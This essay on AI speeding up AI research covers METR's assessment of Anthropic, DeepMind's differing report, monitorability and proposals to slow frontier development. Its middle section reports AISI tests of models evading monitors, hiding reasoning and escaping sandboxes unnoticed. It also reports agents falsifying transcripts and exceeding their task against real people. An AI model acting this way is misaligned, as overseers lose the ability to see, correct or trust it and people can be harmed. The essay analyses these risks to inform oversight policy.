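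Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index had already begun growing 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. If Anthropic's models sped up by the same amount then, the company is now advancing more than three times as fast as before 2024.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. AI still can't independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR of "signs of life".

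Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

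A more serious gap is that METR did not finish its planned check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusion. The assessment therefore provides good evidence that capabilities sped up but none about whether safety work did.

Outsiders would have had trouble noticing the acceleration on their own. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The trend becomes clear only when internal models are included. Even Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Public models are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving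 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### What a doubling means for researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double overall growth, because ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. If methods used to contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and its causes.

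Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' time. In Cotra's simple model, labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so doubling output with the same compute takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Later improvements are also harder to find. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies each researcher's work by about ten, close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report.

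This calculation would fail if extra labour were nearly useless without more large experiments, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implied. METR's finding is some evidence against that estimate, if AI caused most of the acceleration. But AI might also have helped by reducing the compute each experiment needs, which would let the company run more experiments on the same chips.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

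Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development. AI had automated some components, but people were still involved.

According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

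In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster releases. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

The interview and the October report could both be right. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster. AI could also be doing a large part of the work while improvements get harder to find, which would keep progress at the old pace. Kavukcuoglu's remark is the weaker evidence because "a major factor" is not a measurement. For now, one frontier company appears to have doubled its pace and another reported no significant change, so the evidence doesn't support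 applying METR's figure to the whole industry.

### Can people still oversee AI agents?

Capability growth would be less worrying if people could reliably see and stop what AI systems were doing. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed measuring how much of a company's research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents, along with compute allocation. The first two measurements should be considered together because a company is losing control of its own work if AI takes over more of the research while people can stop fewer of its mistakes in time.

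The measure of AI's contribution needs a careful definition. IT之家's report on the September release says Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. But by May, Claude had already written more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Writing the code for an experiment contributes much less than choosing the experiment, so a company could make AI's role look large or small by changing what it counts.

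Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Its technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

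The Chinese news site ifeng describes an experiment in which AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond six-minute problems. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't detect a plan the model works out without writing it down.

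AISI also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones, though they struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. This shows what models can do when asked, but AISI gave no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use.

In the third experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. A monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protections, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

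The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version AISI tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. These results are a good reason to improve monitors rather than abandon them. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

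### Having AI do the safety research

If AI can make capability researchers ten times as productive, it might do the same for safety researchers. A company could then use compute to do much of its safety work, and the shortage of experienced people would matter less.

An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 makes this look plausible. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The worst expected result was the weak model's own performance, and the best was the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the two in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour.

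The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method they found also didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as Anthropic's commercial ones. The comparison also favours the agents because 800 hours is about ten times what two people work in a week. The work was still cheap for a result that would have interested many safety researchers a year earlier.

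AI is especially good at research with a fixed goal and an automatic score. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Capability research has many goals such as making training cheaper or raising a benchmark score. Safety research has some goals like these, but it also has to answer questions such as whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested. An invented example shows how this could hold safety back. Two projects each take ten weeks. The capability project needs nine weeks of coding and experiments and one week of human judgement, while the safety project needs six and four. If both teams use the same AI to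 do the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the capability project takes 1.9 weeks and the safety project takes 4.6. The capability project is then 5.3 times as fast as before, and the safety project is 2.2 times as fast.

AI may get better at the judgement as well. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, made a better choice than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor, and another Claude model did the judging, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, though they are better evidence of improvement from one model to the next.

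### Checking the work

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once AI produces code faster than people can read it. Something similar has already happened in computer security, where Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and defenders now struggle to fix them quickly enough. A safety team with thousands of AIs doing research could likewise find more dangerous behaviours than its people can deal with.

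Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 safety results and 5% of them wrongly make a method look safe. If people have time to check 100 at random, they will find about five of the 50 errors. An AI reviewer could check them all, but it might miss the same errors the agents do. Anthropic found that its automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. At that rate, an AI reviewer would miss about 33 of the 50 errors.

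Mistakes may not be accidental. An agent that learned in training to seek high scores could learn to produce results that persuade reviewers, whether or not the results are true. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR found falsified material in some of the agents' transcripts. If models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, reviewers will have less evidence to use as their workload grows.

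It makes sense to start by giving AI agents safety work that people can check easily. For example, agents can look for ways around a model's safeguards, and a person can check each attack by trying it. Agents can also repeat published experiments and fix security holes. A company should be much slower to trust an AI system's conclusion that its successor is safe. Before relying on such conclusions, the company could plant known errors in the agents' work and measure how many its reviewers find.

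### Moving resources when AI research speeds up

IFP proposes moving resources out of risky automated AI research once that research crosses a threshold. This depends on someone being able to tell when it has. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" shows how hard this can be. A company crosses it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

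Anthropic said in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra compared the threshold's definition with METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed it. METR had a similar disagreement with the company over earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

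With an estimate of two and a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, argument cannot settle whether growth is above or below two. A company could avoid some of this dispute by setting the trigger well below the level it considers dangerous. A trigger at 1.5 would coincide with the bottom of METR's main confidence interval, so Anthropic would have had a strong case for acting. The company should also decide beforehand who judges whether the trigger has been reached, because if it judges alone, it can always delay by asking for more data.

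Moving resources to safety would have a limited effect while capabilities kept accelerating, as the example at the start showed. This would help most if safety researchers had good projects waiting for compute. If they lacked reviewers instead, the company would do better to slow capabilities research and use the compute to serve customers.

### Slowing capability research

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down and gives two reasons for Amodei's change of mind. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. Amodei also worries that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could hijack computers across the whole internet. This is one person's forecast, made without a calculation, but several companies have had similar,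 less severe incidents.

The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its training processes as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law got in the way. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators.

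Amodei thinks slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Safety researchers can now study those behaviours directly, so he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Halving the pace would add 18 months if models would otherwise reach such a level in 18 months, but only 12 if they are a year away, as a simple extrapolation in Cotra's post suggests.

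*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess their risks, accept tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work among their staff. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the work of building its successors, and it would slow frontier AI development as a whole. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

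Critics can fairly point out that Amodei published the September essay while METR was at Anthropic collecting the data that showed the company's pace had doubled (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic could answer that one company's restraint achieves little, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether it was waiting for others to slow down or never intended to.

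### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

A narrower rule would let a company sell its newest models but not use them for AI research. This would restrict the use that causes the acceleration, and customers would lose little. Suppose the newest models make researchers ten times as productive, and last year's make them four times as productive. Under Cotra's square-root rule, a company limited to last year's models would develop better methods twice as fast as it would without AI, instead of 3.2 times as fast with the newest models. Its progress on methods would slow by about 37%.

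The rule would slow safety research too, unless that research were exempt. An exemption would bring back the problem of telling safety research from capability research, and a capability project mislabelled as safety would be able to use the company's best AI system. The rule would also have to cover customers, because a rival could otherwise buy access to the model and use it for its own capability research.

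A limit on the compute AI research agents may use would be less drastic. It would let safety teams use the newest model, and an auditor could check compliance with the same records that a compute floor requires. But agents become more efficient, so a regulator would have to lower the limit over time to keep the same effect.

### Capping the risk

A regulator could instead set a maximum level of risk and let companies choose how to stay below it. The AI Futures Project's examples include legal limits of this kind. A cap addresses the danger directly. A company could go faster if it found a better safety method, but would otherwise have to wait.

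The cap has to be low because the risks from different companies add up. If each of six companies has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance that at least one does so is 5.9% in the first year and 26% over five years. A regulator willing to accept a total risk of only 1% a year would have to limit each company to about 0.17%.

Nobody can estimate risks that precisely. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

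If a company estimates its risk at 0.1% and the true risk is ten times higher, it will appear to be under the 0.17% limit while far exceeding it. The company also has a reason to prefer the lower of two plausible estimates. A cap is therefore safer when independent assessors produce the estimate and there is a rule for resolving their disagreements, such as using the highest credible figure. Using the highest figure would make the cap stricter than it looks, and companies would probably object.

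Uncertainty about risk is as much an argument against continuing at full speed as against slowing down. People often use it to oppose slowing down because the danger might be small, but it might also be large. Greenblatt and others underestimated this year's acceleration, and a company that waits for precise figures may get them too late to use.

### What the 2026 pauses achieved

OpenAI has shown that a frontier company can briefly pause some of its work without an international agreement. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In November OpenAI reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within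 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Those are useful changes, and the company might have put them off if training had continued. But the pauses were far too short to change the balance between capabilities and safety. Even if both pauses had stopped all capability research, which they didn't, they would have cut the year's research time by about 25 days, or 7%, while offsetting a doubling of speed would require cutting the pace by half.

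Pauses can also interrupt safety work. During one of AISI's own tests in the summer, AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI stopped its highest-risk cybersecurity tests in response. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most of its evaluations, after tightening controls on internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests. While the tests were on hold, developers could keep improving their models. A rule that pauses testing after an incident should therefore also pause training of the same models, or safety work will fall further behind.

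### Objections to slowing down

Many people worry that a rival country would catch up. Amodei shares this concern and wants to keep restricting exports of AI technology to China while seeking an agreement on safety. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a one-year lead gives a rough limit on what the United States could do alone. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese ones continued at the old American pace, the lead would last two years. American companies would make one year's worth of progress in that time, so safety researchers would gain 12 months. Gaining those 12 months, the bottom of the range Amodei hopes for, would use up the entire lead.

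The lead could last longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, since they would have fewer advances to copy. It could end sooner if they stole an unreleased model. In either case, tighter security at American companies would give safety work more time without slowing anything down.

Delay also harms people who need what AI could provide. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom, who proposed differential technological development, compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will die eventually unless something prevents it, and superintelligence might. Bostrom finds that if only existing people count, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

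About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If safe superintelligence would have saved all of them, and we count only people alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by at least about 0.75 percentage points. Reducing the risk from 10% to 8% would justify the wait, but reducing it to 9.5% would not. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a longer delay, because a catastrophe would prevent those generations from existing.

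Bostrom's argument against delay is therefore strong when the delay would achieve nothing, but weak if safety researchers can use the time well. Under many assumptions, Bostrom himself favours moving quickly towards advanced AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

The AI Futures Project makes the opposite objection to Amodei's plan, that it is too weak. The project's own proposed floors would leave at most 5% of a company's compute for capability research, while Amodei stresses that pacing would not halt training or technical progress. The one step Anthropic has taken alone also doesn't slow anything. METR had deep access to the company and found that its progress had roughly doubled, but METR had no power to act on that finding.

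Anthropic could strengthen the plan without waiting for its rivals by agreeing in advance how it would respond to the evaluators' findings. For example, it could agree to cut compute for capability research if they found that capabilities were growing more than 1.5 times as fast as before and that monitors were missing more escapes than they did with the previous model. The cut would last until one of those trends reversed. Anthropic would probably accept only a small cut while competitors were free to continue, but even that would show whether the evaluators' findings could change what the company does.
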